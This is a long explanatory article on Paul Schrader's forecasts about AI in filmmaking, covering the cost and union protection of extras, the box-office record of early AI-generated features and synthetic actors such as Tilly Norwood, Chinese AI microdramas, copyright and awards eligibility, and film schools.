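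Even if writers clearly won in court, Schrader might not gain much control. Hollywood screenwriters usually sign over the copyright in their scripts to the company that pays for them, so for many of his films, a studio would hold the right to object to the training or sell a licence for it.

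## Whether studios will stop paying extras

Schrader asked of extras, "Why don't we just make them?" That idea is easier to test than his forecast about scripts, because a union contract sets extras' pay and limits how studios may replace them. Studios have used digital people at the back of large crowds for decades, and generative AI will probably let them use more. But extras near the leads are harder to replace, and paying them costs a big film less than Schrader implied.

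### What an extra costs

His figure of $180 a day is out of date. The minimum was $224 when he spoke, according to the *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. The minimum rose to $231 on 1 July 2026 and will reach $252 in 2029. Andrew Susskind, a former producer who teaches at Drexel University, gave the $180 figure during the 2023 strikes (Michigan Public, 2023). Even then it was slightly low, since extras typically earned $187 for an eight-hour day, according to Capital & Main's *Background Actors Say Fears of Being Replaced by AI Come From Their Experiences*.

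Pension and health contributions add 21.5% to the wage and bring the daily cost to about $281, according to SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026), a guide for low-budget producers. *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026) lists smaller supplements, such as $21.50 for wearing a corset and $35 for arriving with self-styled period hair. Extras now receive at least three hours' pay, or about $87, for a fitting on an earlier day. The production also pays for costumes, meals, overtime and the crew who manage the crowd. Ellen Vieira told Capital & Main that she was one of about 50 make-up artists who looked after the extras on *Oppenheimer* all day for a week. Much of the money a studio would save by generating a crowd would therefore come from the wages of people other than the extras.

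Suppose a film needs 200 extras for 10 days. At Schrader's rate, their base pay is 200 × 10 × $180, or $360,000. At the current rate it is $462,000, and with pension and health contributions about $561,000. *Wicked*, the film he complained about, reportedly cost around $150 million, so this crowd would take less than 0.4% of such a budget. Doubling the figure to allow for costumes, meals and crew would still leave it under 1%. (*Wicked* was shot mainly in England, where the American rates for extras don't normally apply, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.)

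On a $3 million drama, the same crowd would take almost a fifth of the budget, which is why small films avoid crowds. Such a film would more typically hire 20 extras for five days, for about $28,000, or 1% of the budget. AI would matter most to a modest film whose story needs a crowd, such as a boxing drama that ends in a packed arena. Without AI, the producer would probably cut that scene or shoot it with the seats in darkness, so generating the crowd would improve the film without putting many extras out of work.

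Other people have claimed much larger savings. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who acted in *Marty Supreme*, complained that the film "wasted millions" on human extras, as No Film School's *'Just Put 100 Tilly Norwoods In There'* reported. At current union rates, 150 extras cost about $42,000 a day including contributions, so a production would have to hire all of them for 48 days to spend $2 million. Overtime and 1950s costumes would raise the daily cost, but "millions" still sounds high.

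### How studios already multiply crowds

In one older method, called crowd tiling, the director fixes the camera and films a group of extras in one block of seats. The group then moves to the next block, perhaps swapping hats and coats, and the crew films again. An effects artist combines the shots into one picture. With 25 positions, 200 people can fill 5,000 seats. In another method, artists build digital figures, give them recorded movements, and use software to steer each one by simple rules. The battles in *The Lord of the Rings* used such a program, called Massive.

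These methods had already ended the largest casting calls before generative AI arrived. Mark Goldstein runs Central Casting, the Burbank agency that has supplied Hollywood's extras for a century. In the Los Angeles Times' *After a century in Hollywood, background actors face changes* (2025), he recalled that the agency used to fill an arena with 5,000 or 10,000 people for a shoot.

Tiling and simulation take a lot of preparation, which is worthwhile for a stadium crowd but not for a dozen people in a restaurant. Generative AI reduces that preparation because an artist can describe the diners, or start with a shot of six real ones and ask the software for more. The extras at risk are therefore those in small and medium-sized crowds, which were previously cheaper to hire than to create digitally.

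Studios pay extras by the day, however many shots they appear in. The cost of a generated crowd depends largely on the number of shots, because somebody has to check each one for continuity, such as whether a woman in a green hat is still at the same table when the camera turns round. A ballroom scene with three long takes might be cheap to generate, but the same scene cut into 150 short shots could cost more than hiring the dancers.

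### What extras add to a scene

Live extras and lead actors react to each other. If a man slaps his wife in a restaurant scene, the people at the next table stop eating and then pretend they didn't see. The lead actors notice the silence and may play the rest of the scene more quietly. An extra can also hand over a plate, block a doorway or bump into the hero. The actors can't react to a generated crowd added after filming, even if it seems to react to them.

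SAG-AFTRA describes extras as essential to a scene's "tone, mood and atmosphere", and Vieira predicted that scenes without them would lack texture. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, and neither offers a test in which viewers compared live crowds with generated ones. The argument is convincing for extras at the table next to the leads, but much less so for a blurred figure at the far end of the room. A director can also hire ten people to sit near the leads and generate the other forty, which would keep most of what live extras contribute but remove most of the jobs.

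### Consent, pay and the minimum number of humans

The 2023 contract made it harder for studios to copy extras. Under the rules in SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer needs an extra's informed consent to create a digital replica and, except for minor changes, to use it in scenes the extra did not perform. The consent must include a reasonably specific description of the use and can't be hidden in the small print. According to SAG-AFTRA's *How does the 48-hour notice for scanning work?*, the producer must tell the extra about a scan two days ahead, or at hiring if the scan is less than two days away. Each use in another project requires new consent and at least another day's pay.

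The pay for making an extra's replica also covers its use within the same film. The contract forbids using the replica to avoid hiring the extra for work they would otherwise have had, but the extra may find it hard to prove what that work would have been. If the replica plays a principal part, the extra must receive a principal performer's pay. If the producer alters an extra's lips to add dialogue, the extra becomes a day performer, whose minimum pay is now $1,283.

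Extras' strongest protection is the minimum number of humans a production must use. The contract covers the first 85 extras on a feature film and, since July 2026, the first 26 on a television programme, according to Hochfeld, whose company Everyset sells software for managing extras. Beyond those numbers, producers can hire non-union extras. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) states that humans must fill the covered places and that producers can't use replicas to avoid this requirement.

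In the example of 200 extras, 85 would have to be human, and the producer could use replicas for the other 115 if the people copied agreed. That limits the saving to about $323,000 of the $561,000, or less if the producer would otherwise have hired cheaper non-union extras for those places. On a television drama with 20 extras in a bar, the rule protects all of them. But it doesn't require a scene to have extras, so a director could rewrite the scene for an empty bar and the production wouldn't have to pay any.

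In its bulletin, the union also argued that producers who have to hire humans anyway have little reason to buy "expensive digital replicas". This argument was reasonable in July 2024 but depends on replicas staying expensive. Producers can now build one from footage they shot for the film, without a scan. The 2026 contract gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The contract also bars studios from using replicas during a strike to do work the extras could have refused. Producers need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but they have to tell the extra what it is only if somebody asks.

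### "Significant additional value"

A studio could avoid copying anyone by inventing its extras. Under the 2026 contract, a synthetic actor is a "Synthetic" if it passes for a real performer, has no human voice and fills a role the producer hasn't hired anyone to play. Schrader's Eastwood lookalike wouldn't count, because viewers would recognise Eastwood. The producer would probably need his consent and, under the new contract, would owe him at least a day performer's rate.

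Studios have agreed that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The contract doesn't define that phrase, but the producer has to show an advantage over both a live performer and a digital replica. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the producer has to notify the union, bargain with it and prove the added value. If they can't agree, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, who can award damages larger than the wages a human would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expected the whole process to take about a month.

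He gave the example of a character that is itself artificial. A stunt too dangerous for a person would be a weaker case, because the union would ask why a replica of a real performer couldn't do it. By that standard, artificial diners in a restaurant scene would almost never qualify. They would cost less, but it is hard to argue that saving money adds value *to the film*.

The case of a stadium crowd is less clear. The contract's definition of generative AI excludes traditional computer effects, so a producer could argue that the top tier would have been digital anyway and that no human would "otherwise" have sat there. A producer might also argue that a blurred face isn't a role. The union's wait-and-bargain procedure may also deter studios less from generating a crowd. A month's delay is serious when a synthetic lead has to be ready for the first day of filming, but studios can add a crowd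 months later, during editing.

The union had been expected to demand a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, that would make producers pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned. The studios refused, telling TheWrap that they weren't using synthetic performers yet. The tax might have worked better for extras than the clause they got, because it would have automatically removed the saving on wages. Under the clause, the union has to find each generated crowd and decide whether a few hundred dollars per person is worth a hearing.

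Members approved the contract in June with 91.4% of the vote on a 19.3% turnout, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The contract runs until 30 June 2030, so the union will find it hard to improve the wording before then.

These rules bind only companies that have signed. Producers mostly sign because they want union actors, and a film with no actors, such as Schrader's planned *Three Guns at Dawn*, gives them little reason to. Productions that move abroad can also hire local extras on local terms. The rules only partly cover verticals, the short dramas made for phones, because a major studio that makes them works under a separate agreement with negotiable rates and fewer of the usual conditions. Wholly generated crowds will probably become normal first in productions like these, where budgets are small and producers haven't committed to hiring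 85 people.

### What the employment figures show

Extras have less work than they did a few years ago, but the available figures point to causes other than AI. Duke University reports that production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. In Los Angeles, feature filming in 2025 was 31.7% below its five-year average and television filming was 50.1% below, according to FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*. The decline began before video generators could produce a usable crowd. Streaming companies had started to order fewer shows, strikes stopped production for months in 2023, and other states and countries were offering larger subsidies.

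Filming figures for 2026 are mixed. Feature filming in the first quarter was 52.3% higher than a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Mayor's Office (2026). Total shoot days fell by 12% in the second quarter, but TheWrap's *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (2026) attributed this mainly to a decline in reality television, which needs few extras.

All these figures count jobs or days of filming, so they may not show whether AI is removing extras from productions that still go ahead. The number of extras hired per shoot day would be a better measure. If that number fell while the mix of productions stayed the same, AI would be a likely cause. Central Casting places about 3,000 people a day and could calculate something close to this, but it hasn't published figures over time.

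Goldstein doesn't expect AI to take the jobs. "We think it survives together," he told NPR's del Barco (2025). His company earns money by finding and paying extras, so he has a financial reason to say this, but it has also acted as though extras have a future. In July 2026 it expanded from five states to all 50, according to The Hollywood Reporter's *Central Casting’s Extras Business Is Expanding Nationwide* (2026). The expansion fits an industry where work is moving as well as shrinking. Jaylee Maruk, an extra since 2009 who often works on *Grey's Anatomy*, worries about AI too, but told the Los Angeles Times that productions leaving California were "really the biggest concern".

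### The extras' case

Some extras say they have already lost work to scanning. John Piccarreto told Capital & Main that in April 2023 a production assistant gave him a choice between being scanned and leaving the set. He and about 200 others were scanned. A job he had expected to last 26 days lasted six, and the 20 lost days would have paid him $3,740 at $187 a day. The production told him schedules change all the time. A few years earlier, the production of *The Mandalorian* asked Nicole Kreuzer whether she was free for weeks of shooting. It scanned her with more than 100 cameras and never called her again.

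Neither of them could show that a replica had replaced them, and both scans took place before the 2023 rules. But their accounts show why consent is a weak protection for extras. A star can refuse a scan and keep the part, but an extra who refuses is easy to replace, because Central Casting has 200,000 people in its database and places about 1.5% on a given day.

Extras also defend the work as a way into acting. Goldstein lists Clark Gable, Eva Longoria and Brad Pitt among those who started as extras, but these examples are weak evidence, since most extras never become stars and some stars would have found another route. Maruk makes the more modest and more persuasive argument that background work taught her how a set operates and what people expect of her there, and that she was paid while she learned. If studios stop hiring extras, beginners will have to learn this in a speaking part, when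 mistakes are more expensive, or pay a school to teach it.

Cheng's argument that cheaper productions will mean more of them is especially weak for extras. If ten films each generated the crowd of 200 and saved $561,000, together they would save $5.6 million, enough to make one or two small dramas that would not otherwise exist. Those dramas would employ speaking actors, editors and crews. But the ten films would have removed 20,000 days of work for extras, and each drama might provide only 100 days of it.

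## Whether a film with a synthetic star can be a hit

Audiences don't go to a film for its extras, so a studio can generate a crowd without many viewers minding. But they have to stay interested in a synthetic lead for an hour and a half. Geo News (2026) reported Schrader's prediction that a film with a synthetic lead, "not a hybrid", would make money. By early December 2026, no film was known to have done this. Chinese serials made for phones had come much closer than any cinema release.

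### What would count as a hit

A fair test of Schrader's claim needs a lead who looks like a real person, because otherwise an animated hit like *Toy Story* (1995) would count. No actor should supply the face, movements or voice, because Schrader excluded hybrids. The public must pay to see the film, and its makers must get back more than they spent. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so a film that cost $1.5 million and has no other income needs to sell about $3 million of tickets to break even, or more if it advertises.

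A film with a synthetic star could fail because the software can't sustain a performance, or because viewers see nothing wrong with the performance but don't care about the character. It could also make money because people are curious, but leave nobody wanting to see the character again. That would fulfil Schrader's prediction but wouldn't support his business argument, which relies on sequels.

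### The first AI features

Video generators can now produce people who pass for real at a glance. Huang (2026), in *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad*, describes a student in New York who mistook an AI serial for a Hollywood trailer. A woman on the Shanghai metro said she could barely tell what was real unless she looked closely. Both anecdotes come from a Chinese state newspaper's report on a Chinese export, and both people were looking at phones. Flaws are easier to see on a cinema screen, and a feature also needs a character whose behaviour at the end makes sense given the beginning.

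*Dreams of Violets*, shown at New York's Tribeca festival in June 2026, was the first fully AI-generated feature accepted by a major festival. It is a fictionalised documentary about the Iranian protests of January 2026, lasts about 75 minutes and reportedly cost $2,000. *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made* (Yang, 2026) reports that the brothers Ash and Pooya Koosha made it with the video generator Kling and their own software, working from thousands of pictures and videos by real protesters. The $2,000 probably leaves out the brothers' time and the cost of developing their software.

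Creith (2026), in *'Dreams of Violets' Review*, found the reason for making the film more interesting than the method, but wrote that it landed "with a thud". There was an unusual justification for using AI, since nobody could have restaged those protests in Tehran with actors. The film is still a poor test of Schrader's prediction, because it had a festival premiere rather than a commercial release. Also, if its figures move like the protesters in the source videos, they are partly based on human performance.

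*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute samurai adventure from a San Francisco start-up, premiered in Cannes, but not at the film festival. The British site The Nerve would have given both *Hell Grind* and *Dreams of Violets* fewer than three stars out of five, and its film critic saw little merit in either. It said both films cost under $500,000 and were made in weeks without human screenwriters. The claim about screenwriters is doubtful for *Dreams of Violets*, since Creith credits Ash Koosha as its writer and director.

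### *Sanxingdui* in Chinese cinemas

The first real commercial test came in China on 23 October 2026, when Bona Film Group released *Sanxingdui: Future Past* (also translated as *Future Memories*), a science-fiction thriller about an archaeologist who must save a future world that AI has enslaved. The film cost $1.5 million and took about $180,000 in its first four days, according to *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026).

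The A.V. Club's *China's first fully AI movie fails to generate an audience* (2026) reported that the film opened on 10,000 screens, so its takings over the long opening weekend work out at about $18 a screen. If a ticket cost $6, that is an average of three people per screen. Stenlund's *AI-film släpptes på bio* (2026) put the total after a month at 1.9 million yuan, or roughly $285,000. Nearly two-thirds of that came in the first four days, so word of mouth evidently didn't bring in many more people. After the cinemas' share, Bona would have recovered about a tenth of its budget. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) gives a much higher cost, tens of millions of yuan, which would make the loss larger.

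This result counts against Schrader, but it is hard to say how much. TechSpot called the plot convoluted and said that the team generated a large number of clips and then assembled a film from them, which is a bad way to build a character with or without actors. Cinema revenue in China was also down 30% on the year before. But the downturn can't explain much, because *Niu Lai*, a crude animated film that a man and his mother made for $200, took $10 million. People went to see it partly because it looked so silly and homemade.

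Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that he doubted audiences would watch an AI feature in a cinema unless it matched the quality of *Avatar* or *Ne Zha 2*. Both films were hits full of computer-generated characters, though human actors performed or voiced them. His objection therefore seems to be about quality, which can improve. *Sanxingdui* took more than two years to make, so some of its footage may come from software that was already out of date when the film opened. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who is starting an AI studio and so has an interest in the technology's success, said that AI output had been "slop" until a couple of months earlier, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*, published on 1 October.

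### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

The first major American release of a fully AI-generated feature opened at one Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. Zack London, who makes science-fiction shorts online as Gossip Goblin, directed *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for the start-up Fable Studios. It runs there until 10 December, and a wide release follows on 22 January 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Whether the film makes money won't be known before then.

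Even a large profit wouldn't prove Schrader right, because the film's main attraction is a human filmmaker, London, who has more than 1.5 million followers on Instagram. Human actors also perform all the voices, and the musician Grimes appears briefly in person. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) describes four separate stories, so the film has no single lead for viewers to follow into a sequel. The producer, Edward Saatchi, compared its prospects with those of *Iron Lung*, a hit whose filmmaker, a YouTuber, also brought in the audience and distributed the film himself.

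Early reactions are mixed. Townhall's *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (2026) found no critics' reviews, only comments from people who may not have attended the premiere. One complained of bad visuals and a lack of logic. Another thought the film looked mostly beautiful but felt sleepy because the story was weak. The most enthusiastic commenter described "a real connection" with the characters and partly credited the voice actors.

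### Tilly Norwood from 2025 to now

Tilly Norwood is the obvious candidate for a synthetic star. Eline van der Velden, a trained actor who runs the production company Particle6, created her. Norwood had appeared in little more than a comedy sketch before September 2025, when an uproar made her better known than many working actors.

In July 2026 Particle6 announced *Misaligned*, the first feature film starring the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood (Stein, 2026, *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut 'Misaligned'*). Norwood plays an AI called Tilly, who has no body, childhood or memories and can draw only on humanity's collective experience (Neira, 2026, *AI actress Tilly Norwood has been cast in first feature film lead*). Van der Velden called the film "funny, chaotic and self-aware" (ABC News, 2026, *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut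 in 'Misaligned'*). The announcement set off another backlash, and in late October the film was still in development.

The part suits her almost too well, because viewers who find her expressions slightly wrong can attribute that to the character, and they don't have to believe that she grew up somewhere or has lost anyone. A synthetic actor in the lead of *First Reformed* wouldn't have that advantage. People and AI are also making *Misaligned* together, according to WSB-TV's *AI ‘actress,’ Tilly Norwood, cast in film ‘Misaligned’* (2026), so the film might not meet Schrader's condition even if it did well.

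Norwood's fame is also unusual because it came from a dispute over whether anyone should have made her. Most actors become known because people liked them in something, and the next producer pays for that appeal. The controversy could sell tickets to one film, as scandals sometimes do, but it gives investors little reason to expect an audience for a second.

### Cartoons, a virtual singer and Aki Ross

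Schrader is right that people can care about someone who doesn't exist. Children cry when Bambi's mother dies. Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer introduced in 2007, fills concert halls with fans who know they are watching a projection. She can also return year after year without a raise, as Schrader imagines his star would.

But people more or less perform these characters. Actors voice most animated leads, and animators often act out a scene in front of a mirror before drawing it. The company behind Miku built her voice from recordings of the voice actress Saki Fujita, and thousands of fans have written her songs. A wholly synthetic lead would have no voice actor, and perhaps nobody who had worked out how the character feels from moment to moment. Miku's success is therefore better evidence that audiences will accept an artificial star than that software can create one alone.

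None of these characters looks like a photograph of a real person, either. The closest precedent for one that does is Aki Ross, the heroine of *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001). The Japanese games company Square spent about $137 million on the film, made her as lifelike as computer graphics then allowed, and hoped to cast her in different roles in other films. The film took in about $85 million, Square closed the studio, and the plan to cast her again ended. This happened even though humans supplied her voice and movements. Her case shows that Schrader's business plan is an old one, and that a studio can own a star without audiences wanting to see her again. But one failure 25 years ago doesn't show that the idea is hopeless, because the technology was far more primitive than today's and critics disliked the story as well as the faces.

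### Hits on Chinese phones

The strongest evidence for Schrader's view comes from microdramas, phone serials with very short episodes. According to People's Daily's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026), Chinese companies released about 490,000 in the first nine months of 2026, some 15 times as many as in all of 2025, and made more than 90% of them with AI. One executive estimated that about 0.5% became hits, which would be around 2,450, most of them presumably AI-made.

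Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) describes one of the biggest AI short dramas, *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, in which five modern soldiers arrive in medieval China with rifles and little ammunition. A team of six, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, released it on 22 August. Less than three months later, it had 1,000 episodes and more than 4 billion views. Someone who watches every episode adds 1,000 views, so about four million such viewers could account for that total. That is still a large audience, and millions of people pre-ordered later seasons.

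Those pre-orders are just what Schrader meant when he said that people would "want the next one". They may have been free, and viewers may have been following the premise more than any of the soldiers. That hardly matters for a sequel, but it does if a studio hopes to put the same face in a different story, which is what investors pay for in a bankable actor. The makers could test this by putting one soldier's face in a romance set in present-day Shanghai and seeing how many viewers followed.

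AI short dramas in China also brought in more than 22 billion yuan between January and May, or about 4.4 billion a month, according to an estimate from the analytics firm DataEye cited by Xinhua. Chinese cinemas took about 3.2 billion a month, by TechSpot's figures. The two totals may not count the same things, since the first covers a whole market and the second only ticket sales. But if they are roughly comparable, AI short dramas are earning more than cinemas in the world's second-largest film market.

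*AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) profiles Oksana, a 26-year-old actress in China who has lost almost all her work in short dramas to AI. She has more reason than most to boycott the AI serials, but she says she is "obsessed" with them. She plays them as she falls asleep and has trouble concentrating on anything else. Her account suggests that viewers don't need a human actor to keep watching, though they can find a serial hard to stop without caring much about the people in it.

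This seems unlikely to carry over to features. Michael Berry, a University of California professor quoted by TechSpot, suggests that Chinese audiences see AI video as cheap entertainment for the phone and won't pay cinema prices for it. *Sanxingdui* fits his explanation, since a phone viewer risks two minutes on an episode and can swipe to another if it is dull, while a cinemagoer has to choose in advance and travel. But Schrader's forecast doesn't depend on cinemas, so he could reasonably claim to have been right if a streaming service made money from a 90-minute film with a synthetic lead.

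### Ninety thousand songs a day

Music suggests that a large supply of AI-generated work doesn't imply a large demand for it. The streaming service Deezer, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), counted nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arriving each day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent, usually because someone used bots to play them and collect the royalties. If that share still held, human plays of AI-generated tracks would make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams on the service.

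Deezer is partly responsible for the low figure because it labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. New songs also compete with decades of old favourites. In China, by contrast, large technology companies including ByteDance and Tencent run platforms for AI serials and want people to find the serials. So the difference between 1–3% of streams and 4 billion views may depend as much on who controls the recommendations as on what people like. The owner of a synthetic star would need a platform to promote it, and a platform that can make a star popular can also demand a large share of the profits.

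### What the label does

Rosen told Ganglani that the public is "highly skeptical" about AI in major features but generally accepts it in short ones. He cited no poll, and one would be hard to interpret, because people asked "Would you watch a film with an AI actor?" may imagine a bad film and take sides in a labour dispute. Oksana might well have said no a year ago. A better survey would show two groups the same trailer, describing the lead as an actress to one group and as AI-generated to the other, then ask both what they would pay for a ticket.

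Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, ran a similar experiment with AI-generated paintings, labelling each one at random as made by a human or by AI. People rated the paintings labelled as human-made higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, the paintings themselves couldn't explain the difference. Blind comparisons, such as the prose experiment in which readers often preferred the fine-tuned AI, exclude this effect, so they probably overestimate how well AI work would do if it were labelled as AI. The experiment used still pictures, though, and a cliffhanger might distract film viewers from the label.

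Filmmakers behave as though the AI label hurts a film. Ben Affleck said he had used AI for "lots of things" in *Animals*, his Netflix thriller of October 2026, but was reluctant to say which. London doesn't hide his use of it, but complained that once people talk about AI, "it sucks all the air out of the room". Saatchi is presenting their film to nervous cinema owners as animation and telling them it is "human-made".

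A director can keep quiet about an AI-generated street but can hardly hide that the star is synthetic. Journalists would ask to interview her and fans would look for old photographs of her, so the truth would come out within days. A film with a synthetic lead will therefore probably suffer whatever harm an AI label does. That harm may shrink as audiences get used to synthetic characters, as Chinese viewers who watch on their phones seem to have done in about a year.

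### The star who works for nothing

The computing behind a star who "works for nothing" can be cheap. Xinhua reported that computing cost about 2,000 yuan ($300) a minute for *Guixu*, a 12-episode science-fiction serial that one person made without any film training. At that rate, 100 minutes would cost about $30,000. TechSpot reported that ticket sales for *Sanxingdui* hadn't covered its computing, which puts that cost above 18,000 yuan a minute, or at least nine times as much as for *Guixu*. Rejected clips and the demands of a large screen may explain some of the difference.

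An unknown human lead is also cheap. Thirty days of shooting at the union's daily minimum of $1,283 cost $38,490, before pension and health contributions. Computing may make the film as a whole far cheaper, but nearly all of that saving would come from replacing the sets, the cameras and most of the crew rather than from the actor's wage.

People are still the main expense when a filmmaker wants more than a quick serial. London told CBS News, as quoted by Inquisitr, that about 31 people worked on his film and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all of them did so for 50 weeks, they worked 93,000 hours, which would cost about $2.3 million at $25 an hour. Some probably worked much less, but their combined wages would still be far more than an unknown actor's.

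Schrader argues that the larger saving comes after a hit, when a human star's fee goes up. Studios already limit such increases, often by signing an unknown actor to options for several sequels at fees agreed before the first film comes out. Some actors renegotiate after a success, and the options eventually run out, so a synthetic star would still be cheaper in a long series. But for the first two or three films, the saving is smaller than Schrader suggests.

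A known actor also brings an audience that other companies have paid to build. A producer who hires Denzel Washington benefits from forty years of films, interviews and reviews, and distributors in many countries will pay in advance because of them. Schrader has said that AI actors "need not be bankable", which is true if the film is so cheap that nobody has to finance it in advance. Its makers must still publicize both the film and a star nobody knows, and she can't charm a talk show audience without writers and technicians. Particle6 planned to start trials of an interactive Tilly Norwood in September, which might eventually help with publicity.

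The best commercial argument for synthetic stars is that failures can be cheap. Ganglani reports that the cheapest serials cost about $3,000, so 200 of them would cost $600,000. If one serial in 200 becomes a hit, as the Chinese executive's estimate implies, and the attempts are independent, 200 serials would have a 63% chance of producing at least one hit (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Two hundred features at *Sanxingdui*'s budget would cost $300 million. A company that wants a synthetic star would therefore do better to try out hundreds of characters in phone serials and make a feature with the one people keep returning to, somewhat as Hollywood has long done with comic books.

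### Who would own the face

A studio that found such a character would want to stop others from copying it. Many American states give people a right to control the commercial use of their own likeness, which gives a human star some protection. A synthetic star has no such right because it isn't a person, so its owner has to rely on copyright and trademarks.

Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't usually give the user enough control over a picture to qualify. If an employee types a description of a rugged cowboy and picks the best of fifty faces, the studio may have no copyright in the face. Its claim is stronger if an artist draws the face first and the software animates the drawing, because copyright still protects the artist's work wherever it is recognisable in the result.

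Courts also protect characters such as James Bond, who are distinctive and consistent enough, separately from any single picture of them. A synthetic star who played the same well-written role in several films might qualify. If the star played a nurse in one film and a spy in the next, the roles would share only a face and a manner, which software generated. Schrader's sequels would therefore be easier to protect than the broader career that Square planned for Aki Ross. A trademark could protect the star's name on posters and merchandise, but a rival could still generate a similar cowboy and call him something else.

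### Whether awards would admit one

Only humans can be nominated for an Oscar in acting or writing, and the Cannes festival has banned wholly AI-generated films from competition, according to The Nerve. In November 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animated feature award because its rules define animation as a human craft. The film is not among the 38 eligible films listed in the Academy's *99TH ACADEMY AWARDS* (2026). China's regulators, by contrast, licensed *Sanxingdui* as an animated feature because they had no separate category for AI films, according to Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026).

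Van der Velden told The Nerve that she didn't consider the Academy's rule discriminatory. She sees AI film as a third medium beside animation and live action, and would like the people who make it to have their own awards. This position makes sense for her company, which could win such an award, but it gives up part of Schrader's prediction. He imagined a synthetic Clint Eastwood competing with the real one for the same audience, while van der Velden places Norwood in a category where no human actor competes.

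The exclusion would most hurt small, gloomy films like Schrader's, because praise for the leading actor is often their best advertisement. The first profitable film with a synthetic lead is therefore more likely to be an action film about a soldier than a drama about a guilty pastor. It will also probably come from a company that hasn't signed the actors' union contract, because a studio that has signed would have to show the union what the synthetic lead adds before filming starts.

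## Whether film schools will have to change

Schrader advised film schools to hire technical staff, arguing that showing old movies won't keep students. Several leading American schools had added AI courses before he spoke, and more followed in 2026. There is much less evidence for his claim that such courses keep students enrolled, or for his warning that young filmmakers cannot get into film the way he did.

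### How Schrader learned film

Schrader, who now wants film schools to hire techies, came to film by studying it. In the summer of 1967, while he was at Calvin College in Michigan and intending to become a minister, he took film courses at Columbia University in New York. There he met the critic Pauline Kael, a meeting that turned him towards criticism, according to MUBI's *The Infant and the Cadaver*. He became one of the first fellows at the American Film Institute's training centre, but resigned in protest when the institute dismissed much of its research staff. He then took a master's degree in film at UCLA and in 1972 published a study of Bresson, Yasujirō Ozu and Carl Dreyer, as Film Comment's *Screen Writer* recounts.

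His advice is less inconsistent than it sounds. In 1967, anyone who wanted to watch Bresson's films had to be in a big city or at a school with prints and a projector. Streaming has since removed that reason to enrol. But Schrader also got an influential critic's attention and spent several years having to write about what he saw, and streaming provides neither.

### The one-year forecast

Schrader has also made a more specific forecast about students, saying that within a year "photorealistic AI dramas will be running through film school bodies like diuretics." The Observer's *It's over for Hollywood* (2026), an article in Notre Dame's student newspaper, quoted this in February 2026, so he made the forecast at least three months before the keynote. The year he gave ends no later than February 2027.

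Screenplay How To's *Paul Schrader AI Prediction* gives a stronger version of his prediction, in which students make 90-minute dramas at home with no budget. The sentence quoted in The Observer doesn't specify a length, place or budget, so the website may have added those details.

Students were making short AI films well before February 2026. Betsy Siegel, a student at Chapman University near Los Angeles, used AI for the script, pictures, video and lead voice of her 2025 thesis film. Feature films are harder to make this way. *Hell Grind* took two weeks, but it came from Higgsfield, a company that sells AI filmmaking tools, and *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* (Barlow, 2026) concluded that Hollywood could stop worrying for now. The two brothers behind *Dreams of Violets* came closer to what a student might manage, though they used some software they had developed themselves.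 Apparently, no student feature of this kind had attracted notice by early December. The forecast looks roughly right about access to the tools, but too early about full-length dramas.

### What a film school sells

Film schools provide equipment, teaching, film history, collaborators and industry contacts. Cheap AI production is most obviously a substitute for the equipment. Several schools have recently spent heavily on virtual production stages, where actors perform in front of a large LED wall that displays the background. The Savannah College of Art and Design (SCAD) opened one in 2021 and another in 2022, according to Filmmaker Magazine's *Transformer Model*. UCLA rented stages while it worked out what to teach with them. That seems prudent, because the wall is much harder to justify if software can put a convincing street behind an actor filmed in a classroom.

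AI can also do work that a student would otherwise have to pay for. Rita Pereyra, a master's student at the University of Southern California (USC), used Adobe's Firefly to make a storyboard of more than 100 pictures in less than a day. She said AI was so much faster that she would have used it even if she could have afforded an artist.

Some of the teaching is now free too. In August 2026 Higgsfield opened an online academy that gives anyone the prompts behind *Hell Grind*, according to *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You* (Patton, 2026). The academy is advertising for Higgsfield's software, but few film teachers will know that software better than the company does. A student can't learn from the prompts that her second act is dull, though. She needs someone to watch the film and be honest about it, and a film school has many people who can do that.

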